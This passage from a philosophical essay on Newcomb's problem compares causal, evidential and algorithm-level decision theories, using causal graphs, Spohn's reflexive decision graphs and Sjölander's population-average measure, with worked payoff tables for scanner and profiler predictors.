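The first holds because an act that never departs from the algorithm reveals which algorithm the agent has. The second holds because no arrow enters ALGORITHM, so learning its value and setting its value come to the same thing. (One could add causes of ALGORITHM, such as the agent's upbringing, without disturbing this, as long as they affect the payoff only through ALGORITHM.)

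The first equality fails when there are slips. The table again uses r = 0.95 and f = 0.9, under the assumption that slips are unrelated to the predictor's errors. Each cell gives the value of taking one box, then the value of taking both.

| Method | 50% of agents have a one-boxing algorithm | 1% of agents have one |
|---|---|---|
| Set ACT | $500,000 / $501,000 | $59,000 / $60,000 |
| Condition on ACT | $860,000 / $141,000 | $125,000 / $52,000 |
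| Set ALGORITHM | $950,100 / $50,900 | $950,100 / $50,900 |

When one-boxing algorithms are rare, most agents that take one box have a two-boxing algorithm and took one box by mistake, so taking one box is weak evidence of a full box. If fewer than about one agent in 8,000 had a one-boxing algorithm, conditioning on the act would favour taking both boxes. The predictor's accuracy would then differ greatly between agents that take one box and agents that take two, so this would no longer be the standard problem. The case still shows that setting ALGORITHM is not equivalent to conditioning on ACT.

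In the smoking lesion the second equality fails. Barnett places the algorithm between the gene and the act:

GENE → ALGORITHM → SMOKING

GENE → CANCER

Now an arrow enters ALGORITHM, and the intervention cuts it. In Cheryl's banana problem, if her act always follows her algorithm, learning that she has a banana-eating algorithm raises her chance of a migraine to 65%, just as learning that she ate a banana does. Setting the algorithm leaves the chance at 26%. She should therefore eat the banana, and the person in the smoking lesion problem should smoke, as under CDT.

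For this reason Barnett intervenes on the algorithm rather than conditioning on it. Conditioning would also recommend one box in Newcomb's problem, but it would recommend giving up harmless cigarettes too. The predictor forms its forecast by examining the algorithm, so the forecast is a descendant of ALGORITHM and can change when that node is set. The gene is an ancestor of ALGORITHM, and setting a node never changes its ancestors.

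It matters that the gene influences the algorithm. Sjölander notes that if everyone followed either EDT or CDT, and the gene affected neither their theory nor their beliefs, it could not affect whether they smoked. The correlation in the story requires some smokers who follow neither theory, or a gene that affects people's beliefs or which theory they follow.

### Assigning algorithms at random

To estimate what an intervention on ALGORITHM would do, MacDermott and colleagues propose the same kind of experiment as for CDT, except that the researcher randomly assigns decision rules to the agents and lets them act on those rules. The researcher has to assign the rules before the predictor examines any of the agents. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, agents with one-boxing algorithms would average about $990,000, and those with two-boxing algorithms about $11,000.

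A dozen agents in each group would be enough, far fewer than when the researcher assigns acts. If the researcher swapped the algorithms after the predictor had read the old ones, the contents of the boxes would still depend on the old algorithms. Agents with two-boxing algorithms would then come out $1,000 ahead, and the experiment would support two-boxing.

Assigning an algorithm to a software agent could be as simple as installing a program, but assigning one to a person is harder. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who considers promoting one decision theory throughout a population, by education or regulation, and asks which theory would leave people best off on average. He uses this standard to compare theories. Promoting a theory in this way amounts to setting something like ALGORITHM for everyone.

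He proves that CDT does at least as well by this standard as any theory that prescribes the same act to everybody, provided that the agents have accurate beliefs and the theory affects their payoffs only through their acts. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition. If the predictor detects signs of how an agent decides (Sjölander suggests eye movements, body language and neural activity), the agent's decision theory also affects the payoff through the prediction. Promoting EDT is then better than promoting CDT if the switch lowers the chance of a two-box prediction by more than 0.1 percentage points, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

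If a predictor reads the algorithm with accuracy q, switching the algorithm from two-boxing to one-boxing changes the chance that the opaque box is full by 2q − 1, which again gives the 0.5005 threshold. Merely observing agents with known algorithms would also give the right answer in Newcomb's problem, but not in the smoking lesion, because agents with a smoking algorithm would more often have the gene.

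### Which node is the decision?

The dispute over which node the agent sets is also a dispute over when the agent decides.

A one-boxer says that a deterministic agent has only one possible act left by the time it starts thinking, so it is too late to apply a decision theory then. On this view, the theory should be applied at the last point where more than one outcome was possible, which is ALGORITHM, and ordinary causal reasoning from there leads to taking one box.

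A two-boxer answers that the agent is deciding which boxes to take, not which algorithm to have or to have had. The algorithm runs while the agent stands in front of the boxes, and it must return an answer then, even if somebody who knew the algorithm could have worked out the answer in advance. CDT means setting the act, so a person who sets something else may be reasoning causally but is no longer using CDT.

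The one-boxer will usually grant that setting the act leads to two boxes, and blame the model instead of the theory.

Some of this dispute is over who may use the name "causal decision theory", and giving PCDT a separate name settles that part. The two sides also disagree less about algorithms than one might expect. If the agent had to submit a computer program, and a programmer would read it and fill the boxes accordingly, both sides would submit a program that takes one box. A CDT agent that learned of Newcomb's problem early enough would, if it could, become a one-boxer before the predictor arrived. James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, sees no inconsistency in wanting to be the type of person who takes one box while holding that the rational choice, once the contents of the boxes are fixed, is to take both.

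Barnett agrees with Joyce that the one-boxers' greater wealth does not show that they chose well, because an agent has to reason from its own beliefs, and it believes that the forecast is already in the past. But the agent also believes that the forecast reliably tracks whatever it chooses, and Barnett thinks it should use this belief too. Barnett responds to the charge of changing the question by saying that PCDT still picks an act and changes only how the agent values it. This is true of the formula, but it will not satisfy a two-boxer who denies that an agent facing the boxes has any control over its algorithm.

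### An act that follows from something earlier

The calculation also assumes that the act reliably follows from something that existed before the prediction. An agent setting ACT doesn't need this assumption. Spohn goes further and says that the decision itself already existed by then, even if the agent had never considered the question, because thinking about it only reveals a view the agent already held. Neal objects that this contradicts common sense, since people do reconsider, even after the predictor has filled the boxes, and sometimes reach a quite different view.

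Time to think does not by itself break the link between ALGORITHM and ACT, because an algorithm can include how the agent responds to arguments. A change of mind can follow from the algorithm as reliably as a snap judgement. An influence that arrives after the examination, such as a chance remark from a stranger, weakens the link if it changes the choice independently of the algorithm. In the calculation with slips, such influences lower f.

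A low f barely changes the value of having a one-boxing algorithm. With r = 0.95 and f = 0.5, that algorithm is still worth $900,000 more than the two-boxing one. But an agent with f = 0.5 takes one box half of the time whichever algorithm it has, so having the better algorithm doesn't make it more likely to take one box. Barnett's ranking of algorithms gives advice about which boxes to take only because he requires the act to follow the algorithm with probability 1.

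## Removing the decision node: how an arrow from act to prediction arises

Spohn also recommends one box, but he wants to keep the idea that the agent chooses an act. He worked out his own version of CDT in 1976 and was for many years "an ardent two-boxer". When one-boxers asked why two-boxers were not rich, he gave the usual answer that the game rewards irrationality, but by 2012 this sounded self-pitying to him. To defend one-boxing, he treats deciding and acting as two events that can happen at different times and have different effects. He complains that most decision theorists use "decision node" as a name for the act and so lose this distinction.

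### Deciding tonight, drinking tomorrow

The distinction is easiest to see in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983). In Spohn's version, a scientist offers an agent $10,000 one evening for forming, by midnight, the intention to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few awful hours but no lasting harm. At midnight a brain scanner checks whether the agent has the intention. The reward does not depend on whether the agent then drinks.

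Suppose the agent would pay $500 to avoid the illness, so it would drink the toxin for $10,000. But by noon the scan is over, so drinking costs the agent $500 and gains it nothing. The agent can foresee this at midnight. Kavka concluded that a rational agent cannot form the intention to drink, because it knows that it will not drink.

A graph that contains only the act and the outside events has two separate pieces:

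DRINK → ILLNESS

SCAN → REWARD

An agent that sets DRINK in this graph leaves the glass alone. Spohn then adds a node for the decision, and its arrows depend on when the agent decides. If the agent decides only at noon, the decision comes too late to affect the scan:

DECISION → DRINK → ILLNESS

SCAN → REWARD

If the agent decides before midnight, the decision affects both the scan and the drinking:

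DRINK ← DECISION → SCAN

DRINK → ILLNESS

SCAN → REWARD

In the late graph, deciding to drink is worth −$500. In the early graph, with a perfect scanner, it is worth $10,000 − $500 = $9,500, and deciding not to drink is worth $0. Spohn thinks the early graph is the right one because the scientist asked for an early decision. The agent decides in the evening to drink, and at noon it drinks without thinking further.

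An agent that has "decided", in Spohn's strong sense, intends to stick to its decision until the time comes and refuses even to entertain the thought of reconsidering. A scanner that detects such decisions therefore also detects who is going to drink, or at least try to. A critic may object that nobody can bind their later self like this, since the agent can still put the glass down at noon. But a critic who thinks that nothing in the agent at midnight can settle what it does at noon must deny that such a scanner is possible.

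### Graphs with decision nodes

Spohn uses the term "reflexive decision graph" for a causal graph that includes the agent's decisions. Each act in it has exactly one parent, a decision, and each decision has at least one act among its effects. Habits, evidence and upbringing can influence an act only through the decision behind it. The value of a decision node is a whole mental state, made up of the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention. In Newcomb's problem, DECISION takes the place that ALGORITHM had in the earlier graphs, but it is a mental state that the agent enters at a particular time.

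The rule of one decision per act holds even for people who change their minds, because the graph shows the situation as the agent sees it. An agent cannot plan to decide the same matter twice, since if it expects to decide again later, it has not decided yet. Spohn imagines a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and, two weeks later, just as firmly decides not to. An observer can say that she decided twice, but she could not have planned to do so.

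The definition otherwise allows one decision to settle several acts, and months to pass between the decision and the act, as when people plan a holiday. A decision can also have effects that are not acts, such as facial expressions and gestures that give away what a person intends. Spohn writes that his whole argument depends on such side effects, because without them a decision could not influence a scanner or a predictor.

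### What remains when a node goes

The graph for an early decision contains only ordinary causes. But CDT, as Spohn had always understood it, uses graphs of acts and outside events, with no node for the decision. So he needed to know what a reflexive graph looks like without its decision node. He began with a rule for deleting any node from any causal graph.

Deleting a node C leaves every arrow that does not touch C. It also adds an arrow from A to B, if there is none already, wherever the full graph contains one of these patterns:

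- **chain:** A → C → B
- **common cause:** A ← C → B, where A comes before B
- **N-case:** A → D ← C → B, where A and D both come before B

The chain is straightforward. If smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, deleting BLACK LUNGS leaves SMOKING → CANCER, which is still true.

When the deleted node is a common cause, the new arrow represents a correlation, not an influence. Deleting PRESSURE from BAROMETER ← PRESSURE → STORM leaves BAROMETER → STORM. An arrow is the only way to represent the correlation in the smaller graph, and it points toward STORM because the mercury falls before the storm arrives.

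The N-case is less obvious. Add somebody who sometimes draws the mercury down by hand:

HAND → BAROMETER ← PRESSURE → STORM

Deleting PRESSURE now produces HAND → STORM as well as BAROMETER → STORM. If the mercury is down and nobody has touched it, the chance of a storm is 65%, as before. If the hand drew it down, the chance is only 26%. So the probability of a storm depends on the hand even given the barometer reading, and the Markov condition requires an arrow from HAND to STORM. But without the barometer reading, the chance of a storm is 26% whether or not anyone touches the mercury, so the new arrow and the route through the barometer must cancel exactly.

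Spohn proved that a graph reduced in this way always has enough arrows for the probabilities that remain, though it can have too many if influences in the full graph happen to cancel. Conversely, he treats every graph as a small part of a larger one, so an arrow in it may stand for a direct cause, a causal chain whose intermediate variables were left out, or an omitted common cause.

### Deleting the decision

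For decisions, Spohn changes the rule. CDT, as he defines it, requires acts without causes or probabilities in the agent's own model, so the reduced graph must have no arrows into the act. He calls the new procedure a truncated reduction. It has four steps:

1. Keep every arrow that does not touch DECISION.
2. Draw an arrow from each parent of DECISION to each of its children.
3. Draw an arrow from each act that DECISION settles to each of its other effects, even if the effect comes before the act.
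4. Delete every arrow that leads into those acts.

In Newcomb's problem with an early decision, the full graph is:

ACT ← DECISION → PREDICTION

ACT → PAYOFF ← PREDICTION

DECISION has no parents here, so step 2 adds nothing. Step 3 adds an arrow from ACT to PREDICTION, and step 4 finds nothing to delete:

ACT → PREDICTION → PAYOFF

ACT → PAYOFF

In this graph PREDICTION depends on ACT, so CDT, applied to the reduced graph, recommends one box.

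The graph has the same arrows as the one for a predictor with a crystal ball, but its arrow from ACT to PREDICTION arises because their common cause has been removed from the graph. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow". If a bystander grabs the agent's hand and forces it to take both boxes, a crystal ball would have shown this, but a predictor who read the agent's decision would have missed it. The shadow arrow is therefore reliable only for acts that the agent's own decision causes.

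The recommendation depends on which way step 3 draws the arrow. Under the ordinary rule for a common cause, the arrow would run from the earlier event to the later one, from PREDICTION to ACT, and step 4 would delete it. But if the predictor scanned the agent's decision and wrote down the forecast only after the agent had acted, the same rule would give ACT → PREDICTION, which step 4 would keep. Under this rule, the agent should take both boxes if the forecast is written before the act and one box if it is written after, even though the scan is the same. Spohn sees no reason why the timing of a side effect should matter, so he has the arrow start from the act in every case.

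A two-boxer can agree about the timing and still object, because deleting the arrow in both cases would be just as consistent. One only has to cut the arrows into ACT before deleting DECISION, rather than afterwards. With a 99% accurate predictor, acts that always follow the decision, and half of all agents deciding on one box, the two orders give:

| Order | Link between ACT and PREDICTION | One box | Both boxes |
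|---|---|---|---|
| Delete DECISION, then cut | ACT → PREDICTION | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Cut, then delete DECISION | none | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Requiring consistency about timing does not settle which of these rows is right. Cutting first means supposing that the act happens without the decision that would normally produce it. Spohn's agent acts by deciding, and the predictor detected that decision, so Spohn wants the reduced graph to preserve the connection between act and prediction. This is a reason to delete DECISION first only if one already accepts that the agent chooses at DECISION.

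Barnett thinks Spohn's theory is equivalent to PCDT and that PCDT is easier to use, because each value of ALGORITHM names an act, while each value of DECISION is a complicated state of mind. The equivalence holds only if agents always act as they decided. If they sometimes don't, the probability of a one-box forecast given the act depends on how common each decision is, and PCDT does not use that information.

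### An agent that knows its own mind

In a reflexive graph, the value of one node is the agent's present state of mind. Spohn requires that the agent know this value. When the agent makes its first decision, one decision situation has probability 1, and the agent knows it is in that situation. Spohn takes this self-knowledge condition from the philosopher Ellery Eells, who stated it in 1982.

The condition threatens to make the model circular, because the whole reflexive graph and one value of a node inside it are both meant to represent the agent's situation. Spohn answers that this value is the smaller model that truncated reduction produces. The full model adds only the agent's belief that it is in this situation and whatever follows from that belief, such as a prediction of its own act. None of this helps the agent choose. Spohn's later talk *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*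 still calls that prediction "epiphenomenal", a by-product of the decision.

Eells had used self-knowledge to argue for two boxes. He assumed that some unknown factor explains the predictor's success:

FACTOR → DECISION → ACT

FACTOR → PREDICTION

FACTOR can affect the act only by affecting the decision. An agent that already knows its decision therefore learns nothing more about FACTOR from its act, and so nothing more about the prediction. In the usual term, knowledge of the decision "screens off" the act from the prediction. The million is then equally probable whichever act the agent considers, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, even by EDT's formula. (Philosophers class Eells as an evidential decision theorist, which is why Spohn denies that two-boxing can be what defines CDT.)

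Truncated reduction gives the same answer for this graph. Deleting DECISION creates an arrow from FACTOR to ACT. Step 4 then removes that arrow, so nothing connects ACT with PREDICTION.

But self-knowledge would screen off the act in Spohn's graph too. If DECISION is the common cause, an agent that knows its decision learns nothing about the prediction from its act, and the argument for taking both boxes still holds. Spohn avoids this by removing the self-knowledge probabilities, and everything that follows from them, before the agent calculates. The agent must not treat its decision as known while it compares its options. The important difference between the graphs is that a different decision would probably change the prediction in Spohn's graph and would leave it unchanged in Eells's.

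### When the desire causes the cancer

Spohn illustrates the difference with smokers. In the usual smoking lesion, a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer:

GENE → DESIRE → SMOKING

GENE → CANCER

This is Eells's pattern, and Spohn agrees with other causal decision theorists that the person should smoke. In his own variant, there is no gene. The desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route that does not involve smoking:

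SMOKING ← DESIRE → CANCER

Here he thinks that a rational person would not smoke and would not even want to.

Someone who already has the desire could reply that the harm is already done, so they might as well enjoy a cigarette. That reply works if "desire" means a craving. Spohn himself says in the talk on free will that people can influence their desires but don't choose them as they choose meals from a menu. The variant supports his argument only if DESIRE is the decision to smoke, which the person is still making.

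The same example shows how easily one pattern can be mistaken for the other. Suppose someone analysing the usual smoking lesion problem forgets to include the gene. The desire comes before the cancer, so by the ordinary rule for deleting a node, leaving out their common cause produces an arrow from DESIRE to CANCER. The graph now looks exactly like the one for Spohn's variant. Deleting DESIRE as well gives SMOKING → CANCER, and the person gives up smoking even though this does not lower their risk of cancer.

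The same mistake is possible in Newcomb's problem. If the agent decides early, an arrow from DECISION to PREDICTION may mean that the predictor detected the decision, or it may appear because the graph omits a factor that influenced both. Spohn's argument works only in the first case. The agent can't tell which case it is in from the predictor's accuracy, because either could produce 99% correct forecasts.

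### Decided before hearing of the problem

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may first hear the rules while standing in front of the boxes. If it decides only then, DECISION comes after PREDICTION and cannot cause it, so the agent should take both boxes.

Spohn answers that deliberation only reveals a commitment the agent already had. He supports this by comparing the commitment to beliefs that people have never thought about. Most people have never asked themselves whether polar bears live in Africa, yet their answer has been fixed for years. Similarly, a rational agent was always going to take one box, and the predictor could have inferred this from the agent's steady rationality. Spohn admits that this "sounds strange" and may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but he insists that it is the only weak part.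 The problem does not affect his account of the toxin puzzle.

The comparison with polar bears is not very reassuring. People can answer the question about polar bears at once from what they already believe, but people who think about Newcomb's problem have disagreed for decades. Spohn himself held a firm view about it and then reversed it.

Neal objects that people do reconsider, and he states the problem so that the agent is free to reconsider after the predictor has filled the boxes. He means "free" in the everyday sense, which does not require the outcome to be undetermined. By Spohn's strict definition, an agent that seriously reconsiders at that point had not decided earlier, so the graph with an early decision does not describe it. The objection does not undermine the reduction rule, but it greatly narrows the range of agents to which Spohn can apply it.

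An agent that expects to reconsider needs a graph with more than one possible decision situation. In 2012 Spohn had no general rule for choosing in such graphs, and he thought nobody else did either. (His treatment of Newcomb's problem does not need one, because it involves only one decision and one act.) In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) proposes a rule in which the agent judges how favourable each foreseen change in its beliefs and desires would be, and takes this into account when planning. The University of Konstanz page on his later research project adds that an agent can also choose whether to commit early or decide as late as possible. This helps an agent facing the toxin, because the agent knows about the offer before midnight. It does not help an agent that first hears of the boxes after the predictor has filled them, because that agent can no longer commit early.

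Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to rescue the argument by treating a decision as a process that begins before the predictor's examination and ends with the act, rather than as an event at a single moment. The common cause is the first stage. The agent can then change its mind several times after the examination, as long as the predictor could see where the process was heading.

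Viger and colleagues compare the process to a golf swing. A golfer's follow-through comes after the ball has left, so it cannot affect the shot. But a golfer with a sore shoulder who therefore decides to swing hard and stop as soon as the club hits the ball will keep playing bad shots, because a swing that is going to stop early is already different when the club meets the ball. Similarly, they argue, an agent that is going to take both boxes already shows signs of it when the predictor examines it. They agree that a friend who takes the agent's place at the last minute should take both boxes, since the predictor never examined the friend.

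Their amendment answers Neal's objection about changes of mind, but it gives Eells's argument a way back in. Once the decision has stages, one can give each stage its own node:

FIRST STAGE → LAST STAGE → ACT

FIRST STAGE → PREDICTION

This is Eells's graph with FIRST STAGE as the unknown factor. An agent that sets LAST STAGE does not change the prediction, so it should take both boxes. Viger and colleagues reply that a rational decision process is a single unit and that dividing it anywhere is artificial. The corresponding claim about golfers rests on facts about muscles and joints. Applied to an agent in front of the boxes, the claim means that no one who began as a one-boxer could think further and end up taking both boxes without having shown signs of it at the examination. A predictor's 99% accuracy is good evidence that such undetected switches are rare. A two-boxer can accept that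 evidence and still ask why an agent at the last stage should choose as if it were at the first.

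## What the predictor reads: accuracy compared with causal influence

Barnett's argument for taking only one box requires an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the prediction, and Spohn's requires an arrow from the agent's decision to the prediction. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't establish either arrow, because a predictor could be right 99% of the time without looking at the agent's algorithm.

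### Two predictors with the same record

Compare a scanner and a profiler. The scanner reads the agent's algorithm and gets it right 99% of the time, whichever algorithm it is:

ALGORITHM → PREDICTION

The profiler looks up a fact about the agent's past that also shaped the algorithm:

ALGORITHM ← BACKGROUND → PREDICTION

Suppose half of all agents grew up in the north and half in the south, and that 99% of northerners have a one-boxing algorithm while 99% of southerners have a two-boxing one. The profiler predicts one box for every northerner and two boxes for every southerner. Everyone does what their algorithm determines.

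| | Scanner | Profiler |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts | 99% | 99% |
| Average winnings of agents who take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Average winnings of agents who take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Expected payoff after setting a one-boxing algorithm | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected payoff after setting a two-boxing algorithm | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The two predictors have identical records and differ only when somebody sets the agent's algorithm. If a northerner acquires a two-boxing algorithm, the profiler still fills the box because the agent is still a northerner.

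Randomly assigning algorithms would tell the predictors apart, because the scanner would still be right 99% of the time and the profiler only 50%. Someone who could not run this experiment could instead look at exceptions, such as the 1% of northerners who take both boxes. The scanner correctly predicts 99% of those choices and the profiler predicts none. This check works only if one knows which background facts to sort people by. Sorting them by shoe size, for example, would not distinguish the profiler from a scanner.

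### One model for both predictors

Sjölander covers both possibilities with one set of equations. His version of ALGORITHM is the decision theory that the agent follows, such as EDT or CDT. He also includes the agent's beliefs about the situation, called MODEL here, because a theory recommends an act only when combined with beliefs.

| Variable | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| BACKGROUND | Everything the predictor uses apart from the decision theory, such as age, sex and education | Nothing else in the model |
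| ALGORITHM | The agent's decision theory | BACKGROUND |
| MODEL | The agent's beliefs | BACKGROUND, ALGORITHM |
| PREDICTION | 1 for a two-box forecast, 0 for a one-box forecast | BACKGROUND, ALGORITHM |
| ACT | 1 for both boxes, 0 for one | BACKGROUND, ALGORITHM, MODEL |
| PAYOFF | Winnings in dollars | 1,000 × ACT + 1,000,000 × (1 − PREDICTION) |

Every variable except PAYOFF also has its own error term. As in the earlier graphs, no arrow joins ACT and PREDICTION. The equation for PREDICTION omits ALGORITHM if the predictor is a pure profiler, and omits BACKGROUND if it is a pure scanner. Sjölander thinks an arrow from ALGORITHM to PREDICTION fits the standard story, but he doesn't specify how strong that influence is.

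If his policy-maker sets everyone's decision theory to d, the arrow from BACKGROUND to ALGORITHM disappears, and people's average winnings are

1,000 × P(ACT = 1 | do(ALGORITHM = d)) + 1,000,000 × (1 − P(PREDICTION = 1 | do(ALGORITHM = d)))

Using this formula requires knowing what each theory's followers would do. Sjölander assumes that their beliefs are accurate. Followers of CDT therefore know that setting ACT does not change PREDICTION, so they all take both boxes. So do followers of "personal decision theory", Sjölander's own proposal, under which each agent maximises its own payoff rather than the average payoff for people in general. The two theories differ in many problems because an act that is good on average can be bad for some people, but they agree in Newcomb's problem because taking the second box as well gives everyone an extra $1,000.

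Followers of EDT take one box if

P(PREDICTION = 1 | ACT = 1) − P(PREDICTION = 1 | ACT = 0) > 0.001

With a 99% accurate predictor, the left side is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

Now let Δ be the change in the probability of a two-box forecast when the policy-maker chooses CDT instead of EDT:

Δ = P(PREDICTION = 1 | do(ALGORITHM = CDT)) − P(PREDICTION = 1 | do(ALGORITHM = EDT))

CDT's followers gain $1,000 each from the clear box, and lose the million more often by Δ. Their average lead over EDT's followers is therefore

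1,000 − 1,000,000 × Δ

CDT does better when Δ is below 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For a scanner with accuracy q, Δ is 2q − 1, so this threshold is equivalent to the earlier accuracy threshold of 0.5005. CDT's followers come out $1,000 ahead with the profiler, where Δ = 0, and $979,000 behind with the scanner, where Δ = 0.98.

EDT recommends one box when the correlation in the record exceeds 0.001, but people would gain from following that recommendation only if the causal effect Δ exceeds 0.001. The correlation is 0.98 for both predictors, so an EDT agent takes one box in front of either, but it does well only with the scanner.

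Very little influence is enough to favour EDT, though. If a predictor scans a random one in 500 agents and profiles the rest, Δ is about 0.002 and EDT's followers win $960 more on average. An experiment would again need millions of agents to rule out such a small effect. So a two-boxer who relies on Δ being below the threshold is making a strong claim about the predictor.

One of Sjölander's two relevant assumptions is that theories which prescribe the same act to everybody lead to two-box forecasts equally often. This could fail if, say, followers of CDT were harder to predict than followers of personal decision theory. If the assumption holds, the comparison covers every theory that gives everyone the same advice and becomes one between one-boxing and two-boxing algorithms.

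EDT's followers have accurate beliefs about the existing population, but promoting EDT changes that population. If everybody facing the profiler became a one-boxer, half the forecasts would be wrong. People who relied on the old record would expect $990,000 but receive $500,000 on average.

In a computer experiment, the programmer decides whether there is an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the prediction. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn by trial and error how much reward each act brings, in environments that respond to the program's policy. It proves that such a learner can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one whose acts are all best given that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would expect a full box and could take another $1,000. A ratifiable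 policy always exists, but some learners never reach one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that compares whole policies. The predictor read the policy with accuracy α, and the boxes held $1 and $10. The agent took one box when α was above 0.55, the point at which 2α − 1 equals the ratio of the prizes. This confirms that comparing policies favours one box when the arrow is strong enough. It does not show that an agent could discover such an arrow from experience, because the programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance.

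### "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers like to taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. David Lewis, a two-boxer, used a version of the question as the title of a 1981 paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* Ahmed and Price, in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), describe it as the best-known argument for EDT. This argument relies on the premise that an agent may know in advance that the act EDT recommends brings the better return.

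The profiler case shows a gap in this argument. People who take one box in front of the profiler win $979,000 more on average than people who take both, but a two-boxer who acquired a one-boxing algorithm would lose $1,000. The difference in average winnings, which the taunt relies on, therefore doesn't show that being a one-boxer makes a person richer, let alone that taking one box now does.

Sjölander's measure fills part of that gap. He complains that decision theorists declare one theory right about Newcomb's problem without naming a standard, and he wants a standard that applies to theories as well as to single acts. His measure judges a theory by what people would win if they all followed it. By that measure, the taunt is justified when the predictor is the scanner but not when it is the profiler.

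A two-boxer can accept this ranking and still take both boxes. In the essay *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a two-boxer who answers the taunt by saying that the predictor rewards only irrational dispositions, and that "it's already too late for me to do anything about that". Like Joyce, this two-boxer concedes that the disposition to take one box pays, but denies that anyone can still choose it once the boxes are full.

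Schwarz's *Poor one-boxers* describes a payment scheme that favours people who take both boxes. They do so because it gets them $10 more today, and the scheme happens to pay them another $1,000 tomorrow. They end up richer than the one-boxers, but the $1,000 played no part in their reasoning, so it is no evidence that they reasoned well.

Ranking theories by winnings has a similar problem. Sjölander imagines that following CDT makes people brood and so lowers their well-being, even though the acts it recommends are good ones. His measure would count the brooding against CDT. A two-boxer can say that the predictor's million is similar, because it is a bonus for having a certain kind of mind. The comparison is not quite fair, because the predictor puts in the million for any algorithm that it expects to take one box, whatever the reasoning behind it. But the predictor has already decided whether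 to put in the million by the time the agent acts.

Lewis argues in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that a predictor can reward people for being irrational by CDT's standard but not by EDT's. Once the predictor has convincingly announced in advance that it will reward a certain choice, making that choice is good news, so EDT recommends it. One-boxers may see this as a point in EDT's favour, while to two-boxers it suggests that the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" already assumes EDT's standard.

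In *Richness and rationality* (2018), Adam Bales defends the view, which Lewis and Terry Horgan also held, that the argument leaves the debate over CDT unresolved. That seems right for the choice of act. But the argument can still show that some algorithms are worth having, as long as it uses averages from an intervention rather than from the record.

### One forecast for everybody

Neal describes a case in which the best algorithm for a population differs from the best act for an individual. A predictor makes one forecast for the whole population, and fills everybody's opaque box if most people would take one box and nobody's if most would take both. Participants learn that the majority, whichever choice it makes, is 80% of the population.

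Suppose a participant gives even odds to each majority and thinks of itself as typical. If it takes one box, its probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

So EDT values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, whatever the majority chooses. Nobody can criticize the two-boxers for ending up poorer, even though they expect to be poor and the one-boxers expect to be rich.

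A policy-maker who could act before the predictor surveyed the population should still promote one-boxing, because everyone would get $1,000,000 if they were all one-boxers and $1,000 if they were all two-boxers. So Δ is 1 for somebody who sets everyone's algorithm, and practically 0 for somebody who sets only their own. Sjölander's model does not separate these two cases because it assumes people act independently of one another. He leaves interactions between people for later work.

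Neal compares this case to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He defends both betrayal and two-boxing, on the assumption that people care only about their own winnings. He suggests that the discomfort many people feel about betrayal is a moral objection to that assumption.

### Predictors that could exist now

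Neal argues that Newcomb's problem, which philosophers often treat as science fiction, is realistic because EDT and CDT already conflict when the predictor is right slightly more than half the time, and ordinary statistics could achieve that accuracy. His predictor sorts people into sixteen categories using four yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. It estimates how many people in each category would take one box and bases its forecasts on those estimates.

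One of his examples divides the population into two categories. The larger contains 80% of people, of whom 5% take one box. The smaller contains the other 20%, of whom 55% take one box. The obvious method forecasts two boxes for everyone in the larger category and one box for everyone in the smaller. It correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. Since the problem requires equal accuracy for both, the predictor instead forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger. It then correctly predicts 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

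Collecting the data would take some dishonesty. People's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do for real money, so the predictor has to convince early participants that it already has a good record. It then adjusts the accuracy it advertises until it can achieve that accuracy with people who believe the claim.

Neal finds some support in a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 people that a computer program had forecast their choices from their earlier answers in the session. Supposedly, 92% of those who took one box had found the large prize, against 17% of those who took both. Of the participants, 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures probably overstate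 the rule's accuracy, because they chose it using the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar. Still, the experiment makes an accuracy well above 50.05% believable.

A predictor of this kind is a profiler. With Neal's two categories, the chance of a full box for a randomly chosen person is 0.8 × 0.139 + 0.2 = 31.1%. If the facts that define the categories come before the algorithm, changing the algorithm leaves this chance as it was:

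| Method | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on ACT | $770,000 | $231,000 |
| Set ACT | $311,200 | $312,200 |
| Set ALGORITHM | $311,200 | $312,200 |

PCDT therefore recommends taking both boxes here, even though the predictor has been accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one. Intervening on the algorithm favours taking one box only if the predictor's evidence comes from the algorithm.

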